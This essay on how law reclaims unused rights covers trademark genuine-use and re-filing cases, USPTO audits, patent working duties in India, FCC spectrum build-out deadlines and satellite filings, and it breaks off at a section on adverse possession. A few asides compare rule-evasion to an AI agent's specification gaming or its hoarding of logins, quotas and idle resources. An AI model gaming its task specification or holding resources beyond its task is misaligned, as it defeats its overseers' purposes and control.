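EU law gives owners longer, but their intent to resume use is not part of the test. If an owner makes no genuine use of a mark for five continuous years, without proper reasons, anyone can apply to have it revoked. If the owner has used the mark for only some of the registered goods, it loses the registration for the rest.

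An owner who has not used a mark for five years can still keep it by starting genuine use before anyone applies for revocation. But use that begins within three months before the application does not count if the owner prepared for it only after learning that an application might come.

The European Court of Justice defined genuine use in *Ansul BV v Ajax Brandbeveiliging BV* (2003). Ansul had stopped selling new Minimax fire extinguishers in the Netherlands by 1989, after its authorisation for them expired. It kept selling parts and extinguishing substances under the name and servicing old extinguishers. Ajax, whose German parent owned the Minimax mark in Germany, wanted to use the name in the Netherlands and asked the courts to revoke Ansul's registration.

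The court ruled that genuine use must serve the mark's basic function of identifying where goods come from, and must aim to create or preserve a market for them. Token use "for the sole purpose of preserving the rights" does not qualify. Selling parts or repairs for old products may qualify, even if the owner no longer sells new ones. The court left the Dutch courts to decide whether Ansul's business met this standard.

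There is no minimum quantity of use, because a normal level of sales depends on the product and the market. In *Vitafruit* (2006), the European Court of Justice confirmed that even minimal use can be enough if it has a real commercial purpose. Pemsel's *From Braunschweig to Luxembourg* (2026) describes a recent case in which the General Court accepted use at a single steakhouse in a small German city, together with the restaurant's online presence and international reputation. Officials also may not demand unlimited proof. According to the European IP Helpdesk's *EU trade mark disputes* (2025), the General Court overturned two decisions against a glassware maker because the EU trademark office had demanded too much evidence from it.

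### Filing again to restart the clock

A new EU registration comes with a new five-year grace period, so an owner can try to avoid proving use by registering the same name again. Hasbro had held an EU registration of MONOPOLY for games and other goods since 1998, and had two later ones for entertainment services and paper goods. In April 2010 it applied for another, for many of the same goods and services and some new ones. It later won two disputes against other firms' applications by relying on the new registration, for which it did not yet have to prove use.

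A Croatian company, Kreativni Događaji, asked the EU trademark office to invalidate the new registration. At a hearing in 2018, Hasbro's witness acknowledged that avoiding proof of use was a benefit of re-filing, though not the only motive, and said that all brand owners considered it. Hasbro also said that re-filing reduced its administrative work, but the office's Board of Appeal doubted this because Hasbro had kept paying to maintain the old registrations. The board annulled the new registration for the goods and services that the old ones already covered. It left the registration in force for the rest because Hasbro had a legitimate reason to extend the brand to new products.

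The EU General Court upheld that decision in 2021. It ruled that re-filing is lawful in itself, but that Hasbro had filed in bad faith because it intended to avoid having to prove use. The court compared this to an abuse of law, in which someone formally meets a rule's conditions while defeating its purpose, much as an AI agent does in specification gaming. Hasbro objected that it obviously used the name for its board game. The court replied that what mattered was Hasbro's intention when it applied, and that using the name for the board game did not prove use for everything else on the list.

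Without such admissions, bad faith is hard to prove, because EU law presumes that an applicant acted in good faith. The EU General Court restated in *Amber Latvijas balzams AS v EUIPO* (2026) that an applicant need not know exactly how it will use a mark and has five years to start using it. In June 2026, a Board of Appeal considered the case of an owner that filed a new application soon after opponents had repeatedly challenged it to prove use of its earlier marks. Marks IP Law's *The evidence does not establish bad faith* quotes the Board's conclusion that this timing alone did not rebut the presumption. The Board cited a General Court ruling that even filing the day after a revocation action began was not enough without other evidence.

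### How officials find unused marks

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) requires owners of registered trademarks to swear, with evidence, that they still use their marks. The first declaration is due between the fifth and sixth years after registration, and another is due with each ten-year renewal. An owner who is not using the mark must give an acceptable excuse or lose the registration.

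The USPTO tested these declarations in a 2012 pilot, asking the owners of 500 registrations for proof of use on additional goods or services. The National Law Review's *Cutting the Dead Wood* reports that 51% could not prove use for at least one item they had claimed. In November 2017 the office made random audits permanent. Owners who could not prove use for an item lost the registration for that item, and owners who ignored the audit lost the whole registration.

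By June 2023 the USPTO had audited 27,009 registrations. GAO reports that 53% of the audits that received a reply between fiscal years 2018 and 2021 led to at least one deletion. All of these owners had recently sworn that they were using their marks. The deletion rate was 49% for registrations that had required proof of use at the start, compared with 66% and 69% for registrations that foreign owners had obtained under two treaties without such proof. Requiring proof at the start evidently helps, but many false claims remain.

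GAO reached its estimate of more than a million inaccurate registrations by applying the 2021 deletion rate of 49.5% to the entire register. The estimate is probably too high, because the audits covered only registrations with several goods or services, which have more room for mistakes. Many of the errors also affected only part of a registration. Only 3,518 audits, or 13%, ended with the loss of the whole registration, about the same as the share of owners who never replied.

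The USPTO's *Post registration audit program statistics* report 35,942 audits by September 2025, with deletions in 47.59% and 5,107 registrations cancelled outright. In October 2024 the USPTO (2024) switched from random audits to auditing files that looked suspicious, such as those with digitally altered photographs. In March 2026 the USPTO (2026) reported that audits since fiscal year 2024 had cancelled 902 registrations and removed goods or services from another 3,527, or 37%. Since that figure mixes random and targeted audits, it can't show whether the register has become more accurate.

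Congress also created two cheaper ways to challenge a mark in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, which took effect in December 2021. Expungement removes goods or services for which the owner has never used the mark. Re-examination removes those for which the owner was not yet using the mark by a required date, such as the application date. A challenger can file anonymously and then leave the dispute to the USPTO, whose director can also start cases without a complaint. The filing must include evidence of non-use, such as searches of online shops and archived web pages. Neither procedure covers a mark that its owner used properly for years and then dropped, so a challenger still has to bring an ordinary cancellation case against it.

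These procedures had removed 2,615 goods and services after about 18 months, more than 25,000 by December 2024, and 86,277 by March 2026. These are individual entries in trademark registrations, not whole trademarks. The USPTO's *Celebrating over 50,000 canceled goods and services* attributes most of those first 50,000-plus removals to the director's own cases against "specimen farms", businesses that build fake online shops to produce evidence of use.

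Some applicants submitted pictures of the same flashlight with different logos added digitally. In August 2025 the USPTO (2025) ended more than 52,000 applications and registrations linked to one foreign filing firm, which had submitted fake evidence of use and forged signatures. The USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026) reports 11 more orders in the six months to May 2026, aimed at about 10,500 applications and registrations. Many of the violations involved false signatures or unlicensed legal work, so these totals do not measure how many marks were unused.

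### Judging use by its purpose

A simple sales threshold would have worked poorly in these cases, because Exxon's $395,814 of arranged fuel sales might have passed it and one steakhouse might have failed. Courts could reject a large sham and accept a small business because they asked what the use was for.

But the courts had unusually good evidence of purpose. P&G's lawyers had written a memorandum explaining that the shipments were meant to prevent any inference of abandonment. Exxon had a board resolution, and at a hearing Hasbro's witness explained the advantage of re-filing. A more discreet owner would be harder to catch, as the 2026 decision on repeated filing suggests. Without such evidence, it is easier to answer Higginbotham's question, whether buyers relied on the mark, than to prove the owner's purpose. For an AI agent, the equivalent question would be whether it used a login or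 quota for work that its task needed.

Even a good test of purpose works only if someone challenges the mark. P&G's registrations twice led J&J's lawyer to advise against the name, and J&J overcame them only after an investigation and a 16-day trial. Trademark attorneys told GAO that small businesses rarely enter such disputes and may choose another name instead. Nobody knows how many idle marks have survived unchallenged, so token use probably succeeds more often than the reported cases suggest.

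Officials who check thousands of registrations can't hold a trial over each one, so they ask for a photograph or a web page as proof of use. Specimen farms, which are websites set up to make trademarks look used, can supply both. Targeted audits and searches of independent shops make use harder to fake, because the owner no longer controls all the evidence.

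## What happens to patents that are not worked?

Owners rarely lose a patent for failing to use it. In countries that require use, the normal remedy is a compulsory licence, an official order that lets someone else use the invention in return for a royalty while the owner keeps the patent. Trademark owners, by contrast, can lose a mark they don't use.

"Working" a patent means putting the invention into practice in the country that granted it, as Contreras, Lakshané and Lewis explain in a study of Indian patents. Governments have long disagreed about whether importing the product is enough, partly because they want a duty to work patents to serve different purposes. In the 1300s, rulers in England and Venice granted patents to foreigners to get them to teach local people their craft, which an importer does not do. By the early twentieth century, industrial countries relied more on the written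 description in each patent to spread the knowledge, and many accepted imports as working. Developing countries still wanted local production, and around 1980 they proposed a treaty change under which importing alone would not have counted.

The United States does not generally require owners to work their patents. *Of Trolls, Orphans, and Abandoned Marks* (Bone, 2018) describes one brief exception, from 1832 to 1836, when foreigners had to work their US patents or forfeit them. In *Continental Paper Bag* (1908), the Supreme Court held that an owner may leave an invention unused and still stop others from using it. The court compared patents to land, whose owner is free "to use or not use it, without question of motive". Congress confirmed the patent rule by statute in 1988. The law professors Liivak and Peñalver dispute the comparison with land because landowners face many limits on non-use,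 such as adverse possession (Crouch, 2012). Bone cites an estimate that owners neither use nor license between 40% and 90% of US patents.

### A licence first, forfeiture later

The Paris Convention, a treaty on patents and trademarks that dates from 1883, limits what its members may do about an unworked patent. Under Article 5A, an owner does not forfeit a patent by importing goods made in another member country. But a member may grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses of the patent, such as failure to work it.

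Nobody can apply for a licence on the ground that a patent is not being worked until three years after the patent was granted or four years after the patent application was filed, whichever is later. The authorities must refuse the licence if the owner has legitimate reasons for not working the invention. Any licence must be non-exclusive, so the owner can still use the invention and license others. The licensee can transfer the licence only together with the business that uses it.

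A member may provide for forfeiture only where compulsory licences would not have been enough to prevent the abuse, and proceedings cannot begin until two years after the first compulsory licence is granted. A patent holder therefore has at least five years from the grant of the patent before anyone can try to take it away for non-working.

Critics of working duties had argued for the milder remedy of compulsory licences before the treaty adopted it. According to *Use It or Lose It* (2013), the barrister Ernest Lunge complained in 1910 that such duties were "vexatious and injurious to inventors without producing any advantage to the community". He thought compulsory licences were a more intelligent system.

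TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, incorporates Article 5A, but its own Article 27.1 forbids discrimination according to whether products "are imported or locally produced". A duty to manufacture locally seems to discriminate in this way. However, Articles 30 and 31 allow exceptions to patent rights and use without the owner's permission, and Contreras and colleagues report that commentators disagree about how the provisions fit together.

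In 2000, the United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against Brazil's law on local working. Brazil was then threatening to license the production of two patented AIDS drugs unless their American owners halved the price. A ruling might have resolved whether WTO rules allow countries to require local working, but the two governments settled before the WTO ruled. As of 2017, no other WTO dispute had tested a national working requirement.

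### Natco and Bayer

Under section 84 of India's Patents Act, any interested person may apply for a compulsory licence once three years have passed since the patent's grant. The applicant must show that the owner has not met the public's reasonable requirements, that the price is not reasonably affordable, or that the owner has not worked the invention in India. Except in emergencies and a few other cases, the applicant must first have tried to get a licence from the owner.

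The best-known case concerns Nexavar, a Bayer drug that can slow the spread of kidney and liver cancer. Bayer received an Indian patent on it in March 2008. Natco, an Indian drug maker, asked Bayer for a licence in December 2010, and Bayer refused that month. Natco then applied to the Controller of Patents, who granted a compulsory licence on 9 March 2012. The Bombay High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014) upheld the licence and set out the reasoning.

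Bayer charged Rs 280,428 (about $5,600) for a month's treatment with Nexavar. Natco offered the drug for Rs 8,800, about 3% of that price. The Controller set Bayer's royalty at 6% of Natco's net sales, and an appeal board raised it to 7%. BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar* reports that Natco also had to make the drug in India and give it free to at least 600 needy patients a year.

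Bayer's medical director had estimated that 8,842 patients in India needed the drug. Bayer supplied about 200 of them in 2011. It wanted credit for the packs sold by Cipla, another Indian company, which had supplied nearly eight times as many. The court refused to count those packs because Bayer was suing Cipla for infringement and could have won an order stopping the sales at any time. Even with Cipla's packs, there would have been far too few for the patients who needed the drug.

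Bayer argued that its price had to recover the cost of research, including research on drugs that failed. It did not produce accounts showing what Nexavar had cost, and the court held that against it. Bayer also ran a scheme under which selected patients paid for three days' tablets and got the other 27 days' free, on terms that took effect a month after the Controller's order. The court did not accept this as the drug's price to the public, because Bayer and the doctor decided who qualified.

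The third ground was that the patent had not been worked in India. Bayer imported the drug and argued that this was enough. The Controller had decided that working meant "manufactured to a reasonable extent in India", since Indians would otherwise not learn to make the drug before the patent expired. The appeal board and the court were less strict, holding that imports can count if the owner shows why it could not manufacture in India. Bayer already had factories in the country and gave no such reason. It also could not get more time, because Indian law allows a delay of up to a year only to owners who have taken prompt steps to start working the patent.

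The court also held that the applicant needs to make only an initial case, after which the owner must show how far it has met demand, because the owner has the best evidence. This rule is sensible wherever the holder of a resource also keeps the records of its use.

Bayer would have lost on supply or price even if its imports had counted as working, so the case is weak evidence of how a working duty would operate alone. It also did not lead to many more licences. Contreras and colleagues found that later requests for other drugs had failed or were still pending in 2017.

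### What the owner keeps

Bayer could still sell Nexavar, license other companies and pursue Cipla. It lost only the power to exclude Natco, and in return it received up to Rs 616 for each month's treatment that Natco sold. If the Controller had revoked the patent, anyone could have made the drug without paying Bayer.

A compulsory licence is thus a smaller loss for the owner, and granting one by mistake does less damage. But it helps only if somebody who is ready to use the invention applies for a licence. India's Controller must consider whether the applicant has the ability and capital to use it.

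Licensing works for inventions because more than one firm can use an invention at once. Natco could make the drug without preventing Bayer from making it too. Two unrelated firms usually can't share a trademark for the same product without confusing buyers. Similarly, shared access might suit an AI agent's idle data better than an idle processor that only one program can use at a time.

### Form 27

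India tried to help companies find unworked patents by requiring every patent owner and licensee to file a statement of working, known as Form 27. In the version that Contreras and colleagues studied, owners had to file every year and tick "worked" or "not worked". If they had worked the patent, they had to give the quantity and value of the products, separating local manufacture from imports. If not, they had to explain why and describe what steps they were taking to work it. Failing to file could lead to a fine, and knowingly making a false statement could lead to up to six months in prison.

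The form proved useful against Bayer, whose own filings helped to establish how few patients received Nexavar. To see whether the form worked more widely, Contreras and colleagues looked for filings on 4,419 Indian patents for mobile-device technology. Owners should have filed at least one form for 4,312 of these patents, but the researchers found none for 1,186 of them (27.5%). Across all years, they found only 20.1% of the 24,528 forms required.

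The researchers blame most of the gaps on the patent office's website, which often failed or gave conflicting results, so these figures do not show that owners ignored the law on that scale. Their first search, in 2015, found forms for only 1,999 patents. After two formal requests for information, more forms appeared online, and a search in August 2016 found forms for 3,126 patents. The office also had no apparent system for checking who had filed, and the researchers knew of no case in which it had punished anyone.

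The contents of the forms are stronger evidence that the system was failing. Of the 4,935 forms they read, 2,425 reported that a patent was being worked, but almost none of those gave the required figures. Only Panasonic supplied specific quantities and values, for the two patents it said it was working. Nokia wrote in 82 forms that it didn't record which of its nearly 10,000 patents each product used. Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, described its award-winning products instead of giving figures. One company used identical text to explain why one patent was worked and another was not.

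Similar companies also reported very different rates of use. Qualcomm declared 986 of 993 patents worked, while Samsung declared only 12 of 430. Contreras and colleagues doubt that the patents differed that much, since many covered the same products and technical standards. They suggest that some owners claimed use to avoid compulsory licences, while others may have admitted non-use to attract a paying licensee.

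The form itself caused some of the trouble. A phone may use thousands of patents, and even an honest owner may be unable to say how much of its price comes from any one of them. Indian law also did not clearly define what counted as working a patent. Some owners claimed that a worldwide licence was enough because it included India.

Mondaq's *Working Requirement Under Indian Patent Law* reports more recent official figures for all industries, which suggest that filing did not keep up with the growth in patents.

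| Year | Patents in force | Forms received | Reported as worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–18 | 56,764 | 46,618 | 12,246 |
| 2019–20 | 81,279 | 57,192 | 16,181 |
| 2021–22 | 115,916 | 55,014 | 9,616 |

The number of patents doubled in four years, but owners reported working fewer of them. Because the forms are unreliable, this may reflect a change in reporting more than a change in use.

India has since made the form easier to complete. Under the Patents (Amendment) Rules 2024, owners no longer have to state the revenue or value they obtain from a patented invention, according to Mondaq's *Nothing to Declare*. They must still file periodic statements, as Sethi (2025) explains in *Form 27 in the Indian Patent System*. Many owners had said they could not calculate the figure, but without it a challenger has less information for judging whether an owner's use is substantial or token.

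### Should every patent depend on use?

Bone argues against a general use requirement for intellectual property because owners have different reasons for leaving it unused. An inventor without a factory, for example, has to find a manufacturer. If the patent were unenforceable during the search, manufacturers could copy the invention without paying. Small inventors would have less reason to invent, and more of the inventing would move to large firms that could bring products to market themselves. Bone would therefore protect an owner who has definite plans and is taking a reasonable time to carry them out.

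An owner who has put an invention aside for good has a much weaker claim. Suppose a firm shelves a gadget and a stranger later finds a new use for it. The firm loses no money from the stranger's use. Bone doubts that the prospect of missing out on royalties from such uses would have discouraged the original invention, because inventors can hardly count on uses they have not foreseen. Manufacturers might try to avoid paying by waiting for an owner to give up, but the first to take a licence could start earning at once. Bone would let the stranger use the gadget without paying a royalty, which is harsher on the owner than India's 7% royalty.

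He would also refuse to enforce patents that firms use only to suppress a new technology and protect sales of an old one. He supports a limited use requirement to counter "patent trolls", firms that wait until a manufacturer has committed itself to a product, then threaten to sue over a patent they do not use themselves.

Bone's objection is strongest against a rule with no grace period. Fagundes and Perzanowski would invalidate patents for non-use only in some circumstances, and a rule that gave owners time to start using their patents would protect many inventors who are still looking for a manufacturer. Someone would still have to judge whether an owner who missed the deadline had real plans, as the court had to with Exxon and the Humble name.

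*Forfeiting IP* (Varadarajan, 2021) is more favourable to conditions on keeping rights. It compares patents, design patents, trademarks, copyrights and trade secrets, and finds that several such conditions have weakened over time. Varadarajan argues that the conditions make owners decide whether a right is worth keeping, which clears away rights of little value. They also give other people notice of what is protected. This only partly answers Bone, because the conditions include fees and duties to monitor a right as well as duties to use it.

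American copyright history supports the first claim. Owners once had to renew a copyright after 28 years, and Bone cites a study finding that they renewed fewer than 11% of copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964. Some may not have known about the requirement, but most had probably stopped caring about the work. India's experience is less encouraging about notice, since a competitor learns very little from a form full of stock phrases.

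Fees are much easier to administer than a use test. US patent owners must pay fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after grant to keep their patents, and many let them lapse. But Bone points out that a troll has good reason to pay, because its unused patents are valuable to it. Higher fees would cause more idle patents to lapse, but past some point they would also hurt owners who use theirs.

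## How do regulators take back idle radio spectrum?

In the United States, a radio licence can end automatically if its holder fails to build a network in time, a penalty more severe than patent owners rarely face. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies to everyone except the federal government, sets such deadlines for most wireless licences and has cancelled thousands whose holders missed them. In 2025 and 2026 it also questioned or reviewed the progress of two very large holders, EchoStar and Amazon, but did not cancel either company's licences. EchoStar sold most of its spectrum for more than $40 billion, and the FCC gave Amazon more time.

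Transmitters using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so a mobile licence usually gives one company exclusive use of a band of frequencies in an area. The company keeps its rivals out even if it doesn't use the band. An unused licence costs little to keep after it is bought, because there are no masts to run, and it may gain value as demand for mobile data grows. Even so, most of the licensees and experts interviewed for GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014) did not think hoarding was a major problem. One licensee said that consumer demand gave it no reason to hold frequencies back.

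### Deadlines and penalties

A build-out rule requires a licence holder to provide a set level of service by a set date. Under the rules GAO examined, a company with a large mobile-phone licence had to cover a third of the people in its area within five years and two thirds within ten. A business setting up a private radio system, such as one for dispatching vehicles, had 12 months to put it into operation.

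The FCC relies on licensees to report that they have met a construction deadline. If no report arrives within 30 days of the deadline, its licensing database marks the licence for termination, then cancels it about 30 days later unless the holder shows that it built on time. Companies that won their licences at auction must also send coverage maps and technical documents for staff to review. The FCC does not send inspectors to check the network.

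Penalties vary by band. Missing an interim deadline shortens a 700 MHz licence by one or two years, according to the FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762, and 777-792 Bands*. For most of these licences, a holder that misses the final deadline loses only the parts of its area that it does not serve, a rule known as "keep what you serve". In the bands that SpaceX is buying from EchoStar, a holder that misses the final deadline for an area normally loses its whole licence there and cannot regain it if the FCC offers it again, as the FCC's *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026) explains.

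Holders can also divide a licence and sell or keep the pieces. In some cases the duty to build applies to only one piece, so the others have no deadline.

### Population, area or service

A population test lets a company concentrate on towns. If 80% of the people in a licence area live in one city, a network covering only that city would meet a 75% requirement and leave the countryside without a signal. An area test makes the company build in thinly populated places too, where each customer costs more to serve. The FCC (2013) kept an area test for 700 MHz licences and refused requests for a population option, because signals in that band travel far and suit rural coverage. It later allowed a population test for one group of these licences, some of which belonged to the satellite television company Dish.

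Other licences require "substantial service", which the FCC describes in words instead of percentages. This standard leaves room for uses that nobody can predict, but officials find it harder to judge whether a licence meets it. GAO found 19 reports of substantial service that had waited four years or more for a decision. The FCC blamed the delays on its workload and the new legal and technical questions the reports raised.

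Coverage tests measure whether people could get a service, not whether they buy it. A separate FCC rule ends a licence when the holder stops service for 180 days in a row, but a mobile company can avoid this by serving a single subscriber who is not affiliated with the company.

### EchoStar's promises and the 2025 inquiry

Dish acquired the licences of two bankrupt satellite companies in 2012, and the FCC opened their frequencies to ordinary mobile networks the same year. In 2019, T-Mobile was seeking approval to buy Sprint, which would reduce the number of national mobile carriers from four to three. Dish promised to build a 5G network and become the new fourth carrier. Licence holders can usually choose which service to offer, but Dish agreed that only 5G broadband would count as use of certain licences. EchoStar took over Dish at the end of 2023.

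By September 2024 EchoStar's network covered about 70% of the US population, but many of its licences still had final deadlines in 2025. EchoStar asked for more time, and the FCC moved those deadlines to December 2026 and some others to June 2028. Inside Towers' *FCC OKs Extending DISH 5G Network Build Deadlines* reports that EchoStar promised in return to cover 80% of the population by the end of 2024 and to build faster under more than 500 licences. If it kept all its promises, the June 2028 deadline would apply more widely. The FCC agreed so quickly that the analyst Blair Levin thought the two sides had settled the terms in advance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants EchoStar Request for 5G Buildout Extension*. VTel, a small carrier, asked the FCC to reconsider.

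Brendan Carr, who became FCC chairman in 2025, attacked the extension in a letter to EchoStar on 9 May. He accused the company of "negotiating behind closed doors" with the previous administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights*. The FCC began reviewing the company's 5G commitments and asked whether to let other satellite companies use one of EchoStar's bands.

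EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, replied that the company had 24,000 sites offering broadband to more than 268 million people (TV Tech, *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar's 5G, Satellite Spectrum*), which is about four fifths of the country. But according to New America (2025), a think tank that supported the extension, EchoStar had only about 7 million subscribers, and some of them connected through other carriers' masts. In June, EchoStar told the FCC that it had met the last of its commitments.

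ICLE, another think tank, cast some doubt on the coverage too. It found technical discrepancies in a selection of EchoStar's construction reports and urged the FCC to examine the network thoroughly. The motives for the inquiry were also in dispute. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out that SpaceX wanted one of EchoStar's bands for its Starlink satellites and had argued that EchoStar was not fully using it. A competitor may have good evidence that a holding is idle, but it also has a reason to exaggerate.

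EchoStar was already short of cash, and it said the inquiry had created a "dark cloud of uncertainty". At the end of May it withheld a $326 million interest payment, then paid it a month later. On 26 August it announced the sale of two sets of licences to AT&T for $23 billion, and on 8 September the sale of two more to SpaceX for $17 billion.

Carr ended the inquiry on the day of the SpaceX announcement. He told staff to find that EchoStar had met its build-out duties and to dismiss VTel's petition (Fierce Network, *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar's 5G build, spectrum use*). Levin thought the FCC had probably concluded after the AT&T deal that it had forced a sale (Communications Daily, *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals*, 2025).

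SpaceX added another band in November, and Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) puts the total for the two buyers at $42.6 billion. The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. The same day, it dismissed VTel's challenge because VTel lacked standing, the legal right to bring it (FCC, 2026). A use rule is weaker when only the regulator can enforce it, because nobody else can object effectively if the regulator extends a deadline.

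### What the sales achieved

AT&T and EchoStar had described EchoStar's 3.45 GHz frequencies as unused, according to the FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026). AT&T got special permission to use them before the sale closed, and within weeks it was using them at 23,000 sites (FCC, 2026). It completed the purchase in late July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion*. For the other band in the sale, at 600 MHz, the FCC waived the existing deadlines but set tighter ones than AT&T had proposed.

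The frequencies going to SpaceX will take much longer to come into use. SpaceX plans to use them to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites. It expects to take final ownership of the licences around 30 November 2027, and a trust will hold them for it until then. A French telecoms union complained to the FCC that this would leave the market opportunity "sterilised" for two years. The FCC replied that its new build-out deadlines were enough to address the concern, but the first falls in November 2029 and the last in November 2036. The FCC also waived the 180-day rule for the handover, because SpaceX will not use EchoStar's equipment.

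The FCC changed its test of whether spectrum is in use to suit the buyer, SpaceX. In 2024 it had ruled that a licensee could not meet its build-out duty by counting satellite coverage from a company that leased its frequencies. It waived the ground coverage requirement for SpaceX because satellites and ground masts can't effectively use the same frequencies in the same place at the same time. An association of rural carriers objected that the FCC should change its rules openly before making such an exception.

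In some respects the new test is more demanding than the old one. By the first deadline, phones outdoors must receive a signal of a set quality 70% of the time across 90% of each licence area. By the final deadline, they must receive a stronger signal 90% of the time, and separate tests cover upload speed and how much data each satellite beam carries. SpaceX must support its maps and calculations with evidence such as ground tests or network logs. If it misses the interim deadlines, the final one comes up to three years sooner, and if it misses the final one, the licence ends. But the FCC has said SpaceX may ask for more time on one block of frequencies, because technical standards for satellite phones do not yet support part of that block.

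EchoStar appears to have made a large gain on the licences it sold to AT&T. Dish bid about $6.2 billion for 600 MHz licences in 2017 and $7.3 billion for 3.45 GHz licences in 2022, and AT&T paid $23 billion for the two sets. It is less clear whether the whole venture made a profit, because EchoStar had interest to pay on its debts, and its subsidiary Dish Wireless and related companies spent more than $13 billion on the 5G network between 2020 and 2025.

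The companies that built the network bore some of the cost. From September 2025, Dish Wireless told thousands of suppliers that it no longer had to honour their contracts. More than 200 lawsuits followed, and Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026, according to the FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (30 July 2026). As a condition of the sales, EchoStar had to put $2.4 billion into a fund for unpaid builders. The FCC then had to change the fund's terms so that an $8.8 billion loan between two EchoStar subsidiaries could not use it up. Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reports that a federal judge has also released Dish from its promise to build and run a national network.

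The threat of enforcement therefore helped move spectrum to companies with plans for it, even though the FCC never cancelled a licence in this dispute. Cancellation would have let the FCC auction the licences again and keep the proceeds for the public, but EchoStar would probably have fought it in court for years. The sale to AT&T was much faster. But a deadline is a weaker threat to a company that expects to be able to sell at the market price once the regulator moves to enforce it. The company can hold idle spectrum until then and still keep any gain in value.

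### Paper satellites

Satellite signals cross borders, so governments coordinate them through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that keeps a register of the frequencies and orbits satellites use. A government files plans on behalf of an operator, and operators with later filings generally have to work around the earlier ones. Filing costs far less than building a satellite, so governments have filed for many "paper satellites", which exist only in the ITU's records and may never fly. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions, far more than it needed, and then offered to rent positions to foreign companies.

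An operator has seven years from the filing to start using its frequencies. Launching one satellite was once enough to protect the claim for a constellation of thousands. In 2019, governments agreed to add three deadlines in the main broadband bands. An operator must launch 10% of its constellation within two years of the end of the seven-year period, half within five years and all of it within seven. If it misses a deadline, its claim shrinks in line with the number of satellites it has in orbit.

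The first of these stages comes nine years after filing, so the rule does little to discourage very large initial claims. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and China filed for nearly 200,000 in two constellations in December 2025. Starlink, by far the largest constellation in operation, had about 10,000 satellites in orbit in March 2026.

The FCC sets an earlier deadline for the constellations it licenses, requiring half the satellites within six years and all of them within nine. Amazon received a licence for its broadband constellation, now called Amazon Leo, in July 2020. The licence required 1,616 satellites in operation by 30 July 2026 and all 3,232 by 30 July 2029. Missing the first deadline would normally limit the constellation permanently to the satellites already in orbit.

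Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon had launched only 180 satellites by January 2026, when it asked for two more years, and had 331 in orbit in early June. Amazon blamed delays and a shortage of rockets, and said it had invested more than $10 billion in the system. The FCC waived the limit in *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), because enforcing it would have held back the only large competitor to Starlink. The FCC also accepted that a company waiting for rockets was not hoarding spectrum.

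Amazon still faced two penalties if it missed the July deadline. It would forfeit the bond it had posted as a guarantee, and any satellites it launched after that date would temporarily lose their priority over systems that the FCC licensed in later rounds. SpaceX had wanted the FCC to move all the unlaunched satellites into a later round. The FCC's penalty is milder because Amazon regains its priority once half the constellation is operating, or on 30 March 2028 at the latest, even if it has launched nothing more.

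The 2029 deadline still applies, and it will be harder for the FCC to enforce. Amazon added roughly 35 satellites a month between January and June 2026. To finish on time, it would have to launch almost 80 a month for the next three years. If it falls short again, the FCC will have to decide whether to limit a service that may by then have many customers.

### How often the FCC cancels licences

The best figures on enforcement come from GAO, which followed 26,217 licences in five wireless services using data up to September 2013. Holders met the build-out requirement for 75% of them, and the FCC terminated 14%. The rest had mixed outcomes or never reached their deadlines.

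| Service | Licences | Met the requirement | Terminated | Holder asked for an extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phone and data | 3,558 | 88% | 2% | 5% |
| 220 MHz (paging and two-way radio) | 963 | 19% | 55% | 50% |
| 39 GHz (fixed links) | 1,672 | 50% | 29% | 100% |
| Fixed microwave links | 10,478 | 60% | 21% | Under 1% |
| Private business radio | 9,546 | 96% | 3% | Under 1% |

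Holders asked for extensions on 38% of licences in the first three services, which the FCC had sold at auction, compared with under 1% in the other two. Across all five, the FCC granted 74% of requests. Many companies in the 220 MHz and 39 GHz bands had good reason to ask, because manufacturers were not yet making the equipment they needed. FCC officials also said that companies usually consulted staff before applying and dropped weak requests. Some of the experts were less satisfied, and one told GAO that repeated extensions had given the impression that the FCC would not necessarily enforce its deadlines.

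More time often led to use, but not always. In the 39 GHz band, holders later met the requirement for 63% of the licences on which the FCC had granted every request for more time, but for none of the 345 on which it had also refused one.

These figures do not show that large companies get easier treatment, because GAO did not sort licences by holder size. One company held 1,955 of the 2,179 microwave licences that the FCC terminated. The FCC also terminated auctioned licences slightly more often than other licences (17% against 13%). Automatic cancellation seems to work well when a holder has built nothing and does not ask for an exception.

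The FCC had penalties available against both EchoStar and Amazon but found reasons not to apply them in full. Both companies had built something and had a great deal to lose. Cancelling EchoStar's licences could have cut off customers and left its lenders and suppliers with even less, while limiting Amazon's constellation would have protected SpaceX from competition. Idle spectrum matters more when the holding is large, but taking away a large holding may also do more harm. A company that relied on one AI agent for much of its work could have the same difficulty enforcing a limit on that agent's idle holdings.

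## When does a squatter's use defeat an owner's title?

Under the doctrine of adverse possession, a squatter who occupies someone else's land openly, without permission and for long enough can become its owner. This lets a rival user act against an owner who neglects land, whereas the FCC itself has to decide whether to act against a company that leaves spectrum idle.

This rule differs from all other use rules because owners lose nothing through disuse alone. Even after a squatter moves in, the owner can stop the limitation period by giving the squatter permission to stay or by going to court to remove them. In effect, owners have to monitor their land but don't have to use it.

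### What a squatter must show

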